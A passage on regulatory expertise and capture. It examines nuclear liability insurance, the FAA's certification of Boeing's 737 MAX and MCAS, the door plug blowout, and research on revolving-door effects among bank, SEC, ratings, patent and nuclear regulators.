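Compulsory insurance is meant to close this gap. If the firm had to insure the full £10 billion, a fair premium would be about £10 million a year. An insurer that recognised the value of the £3 million precaution would cut the premium by more than that amount. To do so, the insurer needs to understand the technology well enough to price the risk, so it has the same trouble recruiting experts as the regulator. It also has very few accidents from which to calculate a premium.

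The American nuclear industry reached this limit at once. In 1957 private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident. Congress added $500 million of government indemnity and capped the industry's liability at the total of $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the $7 billion of damage that Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that year for its worst case. Congress wanted companies to build reactors, and they were unwilling to while exposed to the full risk.

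In 1975 Congress replaced much of the government's share with a pool to which every reactor owner must contribute after a serious accident at any plant. Each owner therefore has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants, and has engineers who can judge it. A sole developer has no peers with that incentive and expertise. Liability can still replace much of the regulator's oversight for moderate harms that courts can trace, but the risk of catastrophe needs some control beforehand.

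### Who sets the limit and judges the proof

A simple rule moves some of the need for expertise from enforcement to drafting. Somebody had to choose the 0.01 in the reactor formula and the speed for the bird-strike test. Supporters reply that a government needs experts for a few months to set a limit, but for decades to judge individual cases. It can borrow professors for the shorter job, as the AEC did with Teller's committee. A single public decision is also easier for opponents to scrutinise than hundreds of private ones.

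This reply works better for technologies that change slowly. Awrey, a law professor at Cornell, criticises financial regulators for trying to perfect ever more detailed rules and for rarely re-examining old ones as circumstances change. A simple limit avoids the first mistake, but regulators can just as easily fail to re-examine it, so the government has to bring the experts back from time to time to review it.

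Firms will also lobby the legislators who set limits and defaults. Tai acknowledges this but thinks elected officials can sometimes resist pressure that agency officials cannot. That seems most likely just after an accident, when voters are paying attention. Congress relaxed the bank threshold eight years after passing its main reforms, which suggests that the resistance may not last.

A harsh default is harder to enforce when there is only one firm. If a drug company fails to prove that its product is safe, patients can often take another company's drug. If the only builder of submarine reactors fails to prove that its reactor is safe, the navy gets no new submarines, and the firm knows that the government will be reluctant to let that happen. A smaller penalty may be more believable than a ban. For example, the regulator could limit a reactor to half power until the operator produced the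 missing tests, which would cost the operator money every day but leave the government with a reactor it could use.

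## Can a regulator judge work it could not do itself? The FAA and Boeing

Since 1980, official inquiries have repeatedly asked whether the FAA's engineers can judge the safety of designs they could not have produced themselves.

### Warnings before the 737 MAX

In May 1979 an engine tore away from a DC-10 taking off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Maintenance workers had damaged the engine's mounting. As the engine came off, it cut hydraulic lines, and the slats on that wing, which help produce lift at low speed, retracted. Investigators blamed both the maintenance and a slat system vulnerable to this kind of damage.

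The government asked the National Academy of Sciences to review how the FAA certified aircraft. Its committee reported in 1980 that using designees was sound, but that the FAA's own staff had fallen behind the industry in technical competence. The committee wanted the FAA to define more clearly when FAA engineers had to be involved.

The GAO reported in 1993 that the FAA had still not done so, and had given its engineers little guidance on how closely to supervise designees, who were doing nearly all the work. Like the Academy, the GAO accepted delegation, but it doubted that the FAA had enough competent people in the right places to supervise it.

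The Boeing 787 used large lithium-ion batteries, a new technology for which the FAA wrote special conditions in 2007. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later another failed in flight over Japan. The FAA grounded the 787 for three months.

Boeing had assumed that a short circuit inside one battery cell would not spread to the others. It put the chance of a battery giving off smoke at less than one in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries failed before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in 2014 that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of an internal short circuit and that the FAA had failed to notice. It recommended that the FAA consult independent experts early when certifying new technology. The FAA's engineers had known which component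 was new and had written requirements for it that addressed the right hazard, but they did not catch Boeing's error.

### How MCAS changed

For the 737 MAX, Boeing put larger engines in a different position on an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. In some fast, tight turns, the new aircraft risked failing the FAA's handling requirements. Boeing addressed this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail.

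MCAS originally acted only when the aircraft was both pitched at a steep angle to the airflow and pulling hard in a turn. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a stronger version that would work there too. This version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it acted, and it no longer needed a signal that the aircraft was turning hard.

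The software now depended on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the sides of the fuselage. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser with their electric trim switches, MCAS could start again a few seconds later.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could overcome. Moving it the full 2.5 degrees took just over nine seconds.

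According to Insurance Journal (2020), the four-second assumption gave MCAS a less critical safety rating, which spared it more complex assessments. Under the FAA's rules, the more serious the effects of a failure, the less likely that failure must be, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld MAX Data* (2020) explains that Boeing's engineers let MCAS rely on a single sensor because their safety analysis had not rated the risks as catastrophic.

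Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The same fault had occurred on the same aircraft the day before, but an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. In March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

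### What reached the FAA

The fullest account of Boeing's internal discussions is the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in 2020. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records and included two dozen official interviews.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found that four of Boeing's designees knew about this, but found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. The FAA's rules did not require Boeing to share the result.

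In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the aircraft's existing speed trim system. They warned in their minutes that calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed with the plan. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of earlier 737s would not need simulator training to fly the MAX, so anything that made MCAS look new could be expensive.

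On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove references to the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official responsible agreed, believing that MCAS still worked as originally designed. The House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

That June, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a designee raised concerns, including about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the designee did not pass them on to the FAA. Important knowledge was also missing at senior levels of Boeing. The company's chief project engineer for the MAX later told the House investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how long the test pilot had taken to respond.

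The Department of Transportation's inspector general issued a separate timeline without recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the inspector general found that FAA test pilots flew the aircraft in the last months of certification and knew about the stronger MCAS. The FAA engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment said he did not know about it when he recommended handing oversight of the system to Boeing.

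Boeing did not give the FAA its formal assessments of MCAS's risks until November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. FAA managers told the inspector general that this timing was not unusual. A revised Boeing assessment had concluded that a pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond might be unable to regain control, but the company treated it as an internal document.

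Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017, when it certified the aircraft, all 91.

The most detailed technical inquiry was the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned it from a team of specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the FAA, and chose FAA members who had not worked on the MAX. The team reported that the FAA had initially delegated about 40 per cent of the plans, a higher share than the inspector general's figures imply. It also found that the FAA had first kept safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated them.

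### Unskilled, uninformed or overruled

The FAA failed to stop MCAS, possibly because its staff lacked the expertise to understand the system, did not receive the information they needed, or were overruled by their managers.

The evidence is strongest that the FAA's engineers lacked information. They did not have the simulator result or the revised hazard assessment, and their reviewer did not know about the redesign. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

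The FAA still bears some responsibility, because its test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful and nobody made sure that the engineers reviewing the safety assessment knew too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but that disconnected groups each had fragments of the information. Boeing wrote its documents as revisions of those for earlier 737s, so the description of MCAS was spread across several documents. The certification plans never mentioned that MCAS had been extended to low speeds.

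The FAA also did little to punish those who withheld information, even though a regulator that depends on a firm for information needs some way to deter concealment. In a letter to the inspector general, DeFazio and Larsen (2022), who led the House investigation, quoted the FAA's head as saying that the agency had not pursued individuals at Boeing over the plan to play down MCAS, citing the criminal investigation and the other reviews already under way.

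There is also good evidence that the FAA had too few specialists. The office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA unit. The FAA office assigned two technical staff to each of the five aircraft families it oversaw. Some were new engineers with little certification experience. The technical review noted that the FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

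This shortage mattered because the four-second assumption came from the FAA itself. In its guidance, the agency told test pilots to allow one second to recognise a fault and three to react. Unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight, test pilots know that a fault is coming. The three-second figure went back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. The review found no studies supporting the figures. NASA had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, and the FAA's own studies of private pilots had found delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes. The FAA had not used its own findings to change the guidance.

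However, MCAS does not seem to have been too complicated for the FAA's engineers to understand. The agency first analyzed the system in detail in January 2019, and several of its engineers said they had not seen complete information about it before. A month earlier, an FAA risk analysis had estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software, because the agency was relying on instructions it had sent to pilots after the first crash. By then its staff understood much of the danger, but its managers misjudged how long they could safely wait for the fix.

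Other cases support the third explanation, that managers overruled the specialists. The House investigators found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts over lightning protection on the 787. On the MAX, FAA specialists had objected that debris from a bursting engine could cut the rudder cables, and managers again accepted Boeing's position. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 per cent said fear of retribution was one reason people did not report them.

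Nothing in these inquiries suggests that an FAA specialist objected to MCAS and was overruled. Managers still contributed by allowing the safety documents to be delegated and accepting an office with so few engineers. The explanations are also connected, because staff who expect managers to side with the firm have less reason to spend weeks looking for a problem.

In its February 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process let the manufacturer decide too much of what the regulator would look at. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*, reported that the inspector general thought the FAA's changes since the crashes had not gone far enough.

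### What better specialists would have caught

An experienced flight-control engineer could have found some of the problems by asking simple questions, such as what happens if the sensor is wrong, or if the system activates again after the pilot corrects it. An engineer doesn't need to be able to write the software to ask these questions, and one of Boeing's designees asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

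The technical review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It thought staff who fully understood the system would have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The team made this judgment knowing how the aircraft had crashed, but it is plausible because the technical questions were not obscure.

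A specialist could also have found a weakness in Boeing's arithmetic. For a failure that Boeing rated hazardous, one step below catastrophic, the allowed probability was one in 10 million. Boeing reached this figure partly by multiplying the probability of the failure by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range:

probability of system failure × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000

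The system itself could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 and still pass. The reviewers said this was not the industry's standard method, and that the FAA guidance behind it was meant for choosing flight tests. An engineer could have challenged the method from the documents alone.

Better engineers with the same documents might still have missed the redesign. The reviewers concluded that Boeing's submissions would not have made the FAA's technical staff aware of MCAS's key details, including its sensor inputs and the limits of its power. An FAA engineer would have had to learn these from a test pilot or one of Boeing's designees. Boeing's procedures discouraged designees from having such conversations. They had to try to settle a problem within the company first, could contact the FAA directly only to clarify one of the agency's documented methods, and then had to send the company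 a summary.

To test the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds, the FAA would have needed to surprise ordinary airline pilots in a simulator rather than just ask questions. It didn't need Boeing's 2012 result to do this, but it would have needed a suitable simulator. The engineering simulator Boeing showed the reviewers did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel. Pilots used that wheel to move the stabiliser after cutting the electric power, and it could be very hard to turn at high speed.

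A test the regulator chooses can still lose its independence if the firm helps run it. During the FAA's later review of the redesigned MCAS, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA said their report contained unsubstantiated allegations. If the staff were right, the agency knew by then that it needed to test pilots' reactions, but had still not fully protected the tests from Boeing's influence.

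For that review, the FAA brought in people who did not depend on Boeing. Its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes an independent team of aircraft safety, systems and flight-test experts that the agency set up to evaluate the redesign. The software now compares readings from both sensors and activates only once for each event. FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated activation as its first two safety issues, so the agency could identify these flaws when it put enough people on the problem.

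The 787 battery was harder to judge than MCAS, which a regulator might have been able to question with general engineering skill alone. Fewer engineers understood how a short circuit spreads between battery cells than understood sensors, and even the battery specialists would have needed destructive tests to be sure. The FAA probably needed an outside laboratory to judge the battery.

A regulator can therefore judge some work it could not do itself, if it can see the whole design and has experienced staff with time to follow up their doubts. When safety depends on a disputed measurement, such as how fast a pilot reacts or whether a battery fire spreads, someone outside the firm must be able to repeat it.

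### The defenders' reply

Defenders of delegation point to the safety record. When the technical review reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. One passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than 10 years. Flying had become far safer since 1980, while the FAA had delegated more and more of its work. Most other aviation authorities delegate too, and the reviewers said the extent of delegation did not in itself compromise safety if the authority was sufficiently involved.

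Many aircraft that designees found compliant flew safely for decades, which is strong evidence that delegation does not always produce dangerous aircraft. If the FAA had refused to use designees, it would have certified new designs much more slowly, and airlines would have kept older and sometimes less safe aircraft for longer.

The safety record doesn't clearly show how much the FAA's own checking contributed. Over the same period, engines became more reliable, airlines improved training and shared more data about near misses, and new equipment warned pilots about terrain and other aircraft. These improvements could hide a decline in the quality of certification. Most flights also use designs whose early faults have already been found.

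The record of new designs is more informative. The MAX had crashed twice in roughly half a million flights when the FAA grounded it, a rate around 10 times the worldwide average. Two crashes are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but both had the same cause, and it was in the design. The average record of the world's fleet is weak evidence that an old aircraft with an important new function is safe.

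### The reforms and the door plug

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 tightened the FAA's control over ODA units. It also requires manufacturers to disclose how a system works and fails if the system can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command. Under the act, the FAA must review and validate assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates certain safety findings.

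These provisions would have made it much harder to treat MCAS as a minor change. The FAA still needs people who can judge the assumptions, and the Act authorised extra money to recruit engineers and specialists in human factors and software. It also required the agency to convene an expert panel on safety culture at companies with delegated powers.

The panel reported in February 2024, after reviewing more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducting over 250 interviews. It found that Boeing's senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to reduce interference, but managers could still retaliate against its members through decisions about pay or layoffs.

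A few weeks earlier, the FAA's oversight of Boeing had failed in a different way. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX over Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair some rivets, then put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and had made no record of removing it.

The NTSB's 2025 report blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers properly. It also blamed the FAA, whose inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with how it documented removed parts. An inspector did not need to understand flight-control software to notice this pattern. Closer factory inspections and better use of past audits might have helped, but hiring more designers would not have helped much.

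A separate audit by the transportation department's inspector general found that weaknesses in the FAA's oversight limited its ability to identify and resolve problems in 737 and 787 production, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. After the door plug accident, the FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and capped MAX production at 38 a month. It let Boeing raise the rate to 42 in October 2025.

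Boeing has kept most of its delegated powers. The FAA stopped it from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. At the end of September 2025, the agency let Boeing issue these certificates again, alternating weeks with the FAA. That month, it also proposed fines of about $3.1 million for safety violations. In one case, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the company unit that exercises the delegated powers to approve a MAX that the member had judged did not meet the standards.

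The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's 2021 recommendations, but two were still open in June 2026. One is to update the rule for modified versions of older aircraft so that it properly covers new technology. The technical review had found that this rule did not adequately cover how changes interact across the whole aircraft. The other is to clarify procedures in the group that assesses pilot training, which did not know about the stronger MCAS in 2016.

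It is harder to tell whether the FAA now has enough specialists, because its published total for safety staff includes airline inspectors, medical staff and many others who would never review a flight-control design. To catch another flaw like the one in MCAS, the FAA needs enough people who can challenge a flight-control safety assessment, and managers must leave them enough time to do it.

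## Do people with ties to the firm judge it more softly?

Most of the people who could challenge a flight-control safety assessment have worked for an aircraft maker or might want to later. The movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, in either direction, is called the revolving door. The inquiries into the 737 MAX could not show whether such ties made FAA officials go easier on Boeing, because they examined one company and had no comparison group. Economists have found better comparisons in finance and patents, where officials make thousands of similar decisions and records show where they worked next.

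### How a future job could affect an official

A firm that can't safely bribe an official can instead offer her a well-paid job after she leaves office. Brezis and Weiss (1997) call this an implicit bribe, and argue that a firm will try it when lax regulation is worth more to the firm than the job costs. Nobody has to make a deal, because an official can see whom the firm has hired before and how those people had treated it as regulators.

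The prospect of a job could also make officials tougher. Firms need people who understand the rules and the technology, so an official who wants to move has a reason to learn both. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argues that this can make her a better regulator, and that she may also regulate more aggressively to show the firm her ability. Even a corrupt motive can help in Che's model, because an official who hopes to sell her silence looks harder for something the firm would want hidden. Some of these bargains fall through, and her findings are then revealed.

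In *Behind the Revolving Door*, Salant (1995) considers a public utility that may decide not to build a power station because its regulator could cut the prices it may charge once the station is built. If managers and regulators serve for the same limited term, neither side can expect the other to return a favour later, and the utility has little reason to invest. Staggered terms and jobs for former regulators give each side a reason to treat the other fairly, so customers may get the power station. In safety regulation, though, the same trust could stop an official from asking unwelcome questions.

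Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, ask who becomes a regulator and who leaves. In one version of their model, young people join a regulator partly because the work teaches them skills that banks will pay for. In mid-career, they move to a bank if

(p − s)q + φ ≥ c

Here q is the person's chance of succeeding at a task, p and s are what the bank and the regulator pay for success, φ is what a banker can expect to gain from misconduct, and c is the cost of changing jobs. Because p is larger than s, the most able people gain most from moving. If c is neither very high nor very low, only they leave. A regulator can therefore lose its best people to the firms it oversees even if none of them did those firms a favour. Bond and Glode warn that stopping these moves would make young regulators more expensive to hire, since the prospect of a later job at a bank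 is part of what attracts them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the motives compete. An engineer at a regulator is reviewing a design from one of the five firms that employ people in her specialty. A job at any of the five would be worth £100,000 more to her than staying. If she is rigorous, the firm under review has a 2 per cent chance of hiring her, and each of the other four, impressed by her work, has an 8 per cent chance. She would take only one job, so the chances add up to 34 per cent, worth £34,000. If she is lenient, the firm under review has a 12 per cent chance of hiring her and the others 4 per cent each, which adds up to 28 per cent, or £28,000. She does better by being rigorous, but only because four of the firms have no stake in the result.

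### What officials did before they moved

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. Slightly more staff left for the private sector when and where their agencies were taking severe action against banks. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, fewer should have left. Many more people also joined the agencies in those times and places, an effect about six times as large.

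Lucca and his co-authors think people may join a regulator to learn new rules and leave to sell that knowledge. That would give regulators a reason to prefer complicated rules, which could harm the public even if regulators were never lenient. But they used totals for whole agencies, which cannot show how any individual treated a particular bank, and they call their own test somewhat naive.

In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues used court records to study 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases over false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and about 31 per cent of them later joined private law firms. In cases that ended in damages, the lawyers who later left had won larger sums than their colleagues. The two groups did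 not differ on the study's other measures, which were criminal referrals and charges against chief executives.

The gap was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the sample to the 75th percentile on this measure was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent rise in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent rise in that of charges against the chief executive. There were also some signs of leniency, as certain outcomes were weaker when the lawyers worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or went to firms with many former SEC staff.

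Court records leave out the cases the SEC decided not to bring, where a favour would be easiest to hide. An SEC lawyer's position also differs from an aircraft engineer's, because she hopes to join a law firm rather than the company she sues. Winning large damages costs her future employer nothing and gives that firm's clients a reason to pay for a good defence.

Credit rating analysts are closer to the engineer because they judge products sold by their possible future employers, though they are not government officials. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securitised debt issued between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected ratings, and Kempf used these corrections to measure each analyst's errors. She compared analysts who were rating the same type of product at the same time.

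Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate were 5.5 percentage points, or 78 per cent, more likely to get jobs at prestigious investment banks. To test whether the prospect of a bank job improved analysts' work, Kempf looked at periods when the banks' demand for staff changed, and at what happened after analysts who had started in the same year, but rated other products, left for a bank. In both tests, a one standard deviation rise in an analyst's chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent.

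Kempf also found favouritism. Optimism about a particular bank's deals made an analyst more likely to get a job there, but general optimism did not. According to ProMarket, analysts' work on their future employers' securities got worse in their last year at Moody's. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of benchmark agencies and found that analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not the ratings of other firms they covered.

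American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms they went on to join, according to 2018 research by Tabakovic and Wollmann that De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) summarise in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*. The difference shrank when outside events, such as a recession, made those firms less likely to hire. Later patents cited the favoured ones substantially less often, which suggests that the examiners had held them to a lower standard.

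Each theory seems to explain part of the behaviour. Officials who may want to leave often work harder overall, but they can still go easy on the firm they hope to join. A study that averages an official's decisions across many firms will mostly detect the extra effort.

### People who used to work for the firm

There is less evidence about staff who come from industry, although a regulator short of specialists is most likely to rely on them. In a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairs, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. Again, the lawyers from private firms were not suing their old employers.

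Barbosa and Straub (2017), which De Chiara and Schwarz also discuss, found more worrying evidence in Brazilian health procurement. When people moved from a supplier into the administration, the administration bought more from that supplier and paid higher prices. Officials who later joined private suppliers, however, had bought products at lower prices. Two older studies of the US broadcasting commission found that commissioners with industry experience supported the industry more, but the effect of their experience is hard to separate from that of their politics.

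The Brazilian case is the closest of these to a regulator that hires from the firm it oversees, because the officials were dealing with their own former employer. Buying from a familiar supplier is quite different from judging a safety case, but the result supports the US rule that generally keeps new officials from handling a former employer's business for a year.

### What bans can do

Former officials can also influence their old agency after they leave. The SEC sends companies comment letters that question their filings. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies using former SEC lawyers had about 32 per cent lower odds of amending a filing after a letter than companies using other lawyers. Their abnormal share returns after the letter were also 3.9 percentage points higher. The effect came from lawyers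 who had left the SEC recently. They may have had friends there or known what the staff wanted to read. Either advantage fades with time, so a cooling-off period would remove some of it.

Firms hire former regulators for more than their contacts. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), a study of executives between 2001 and 2015, Shive and Forster report that financial firms took less risk in the quarter after hiring a former regulator, especially one from an agency that supervises risk directly. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6 per cent, relative to the industry, on the day the hire was announced, and by 0.8 per cent when the hire was a board member or one of the top three executives. Investors evidently valued the hires, but neither result shows how the former regulators had treated the firm while they were regulating it.

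US law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, but the ban usually applies only if their base salary was above a threshold. In agencies with broad powers that deal often with high-paying industries, about a third of regulators give up some pay to stay below it. Those regulators also issue fewer rules, and their rules cost firms less to follow. The prospect of a future job therefore influences people who have not left and may never leave. By one estimate, doubling the length of the ban would reduce this distortion by less than 3 per cent and make it slightly harder to recruit.

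A narrower ban could target the favouritism that Kempf found without removing the incentive to do good work. Kempf suggests barring analysts only from joining firms they have recently rated. Lucca and colleagues note that American bank examiners already face a similar rule, a one-year ban on taking pay from a bank they used to supervise. An examiner can work at another bank during that year, but an expert in a field with few firms would find it harder to get another job.

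### Auditors, Japanese reactors and aircraft

Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit nearly all the largest American public companies. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect auditors. Inspectors need auditing experience, and the big firms are the most obvious place to recruit them and the most obvious place for them to work next. To limit the profession's influence, Congress required that only two of the five board members be current or former certified accountants.

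In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired an official from the board. He brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board would inspect and shared it with senior people at the firm. Another inspector passed on information before joining KPMG herself. A third, who was hoping for a job there, leaked lists for later inspections. KPMG staff used the lists to go back over the selected audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm reported the leak in 2017 after one of its partners raised the alarm. In 2019 the SEC fined it $50 million for this and because its auditors had cheated in training exams.

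The inspectors helped KPMG by telling it which audits the board would inspect, so that it could prepare those and leave the others as they were. None of them had to approve a bad audit. In a study of inspection results, the firm's preparation would have appeared as an improvement.

Until 2012 Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted the nuclear industry. Many of its officials were on rotation from elsewhere in the ministry and expected to go back, much as a secondee from a company does. Senior officials often took jobs at power companies when they retired, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In January 2011 a former head of the ministry's energy agency became an adviser to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

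In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, far above the plant's defences. It gave the regulator that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami caused three of the reactors to melt down. A parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and concluded that the power companies had captured their regulators. It put much of the blame on the companies' superior knowledge, so the case does not show that jobs alone made the regulators weak. Officials who depended on TEPCO for the figures would have struggled to challenge it even if none of them had wanted to work there. But they could have pressed much earlier for a study of the largest plausible wave.

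In 2012, Parliament replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the economy ministry. A no-return rule bars its staff from transferring back to the parts of government that promote nuclear power, although the law allowed exceptions for the first five years. The rule covers moves within government and does not by itself prevent an official from later joining a power company.

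The new authority has been stricter. In November 2024 it issued its first formal refusal to let a reactor restart, because the operator of the Tsuruga plant could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. But the authority also had new safety standards, more independence and a public that no longer trusted the industry, so nobody can say how much the no-return rule contributed. The rule has not cut the authority off from the economy ministry, and in 2022 former ministry officials held the three top posts in the authority's secretariat. The rule covers only where staff go next, and in 2012 the government had few other experienced people to appoint.

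Several senior American aviation officials have moved between the FAA and an association that represents the whole industry. *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*, an article by POGO, a campaign group that investigates government, describes three of them, including Marion Blakey and Daniel Elwell. Blakey ran the FAA when it created the ODA scheme in 2005. She left in 2007 to lead the Aerospace Industries Association, which Boeing helps to fund and which lobbied to expand the scheme. Elwell left the FAA in 2008, became a vice president of the association, and was back as acting head of the FAA by the time of the second 737 MAX crash.

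The third, Ali Bahrami, managed the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. In 2012 the transportation department's inspector general found that managers there and at headquarters had not always supported employees who tried to hold Boeing to account. Nine of the 15 employees interviewed feared retaliation. The FAA replied that 15 people were only 3 per cent of the office's staff. Bahrami joined the association in 2013, urged Congress to let the FAA delegate more, and returned to the FAA in 2017 to run aviation safety.

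POGO does not show that any of the three made a decision in order to get a job. They may have believed in delegation all along, and the association would naturally hire people who agreed with it. That is still a problem for the regulator, because the industry doesn't have to change anyone's mind if it can give a second career to officials who already share its views. Junior staff who see this also learn which views lead to good jobs.

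### Examiners who work at the firm

An official can become sympathetic to a firm without wanting to work for it. Bank and nuclear regulators station some of their staff permanently at the banks and plants they oversee. These resident examiners see things that visitors would miss, such as which managers ignore warnings, but they spend most of their working time among the firm's employees and depend on them for information.

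The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised several of the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not acted on the risks. Beim and a small team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly supervisors. Their 2009 report described staff who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to disagree with their own superiors. One interviewee said they saw regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The interviews were few and took place after the crisis, when people already knew what the supervisors had missed. But the interviewees were describing their own workplace and had little to gain by making it look bad.

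The New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011 and put more senior staff in charge of the teams at the largest banks. The Federal Reserve had also begun to coordinate decisions about those banks through a national committee, so the team at each bank no longer had the most influence over them. The Federal Reserve limits how long a lead examiner can stay at the same bank, normally to about five years.

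These changes did not end the complaints. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, concluded that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 but denied that the finding was the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right. In 2014, journalists published her secret recordings of meetings, in which colleagues discussed how to raise a doubtful transaction with Goldman without being too confrontational. Rotating lead examiners every five years would not change a habit the whole team shares.

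The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s. It has generally limited them to seven years at one site, and they may not own shares in the companies they inspect. The time limit is a compromise, since a short posting would waste much of the year or two an inspector may need to learn a plant's equipment and staff, while a long one gives friendships more time to form. Rotation also discourages inspectors from ignoring problems such as a leaking valve, because they know a successor will ask about them.

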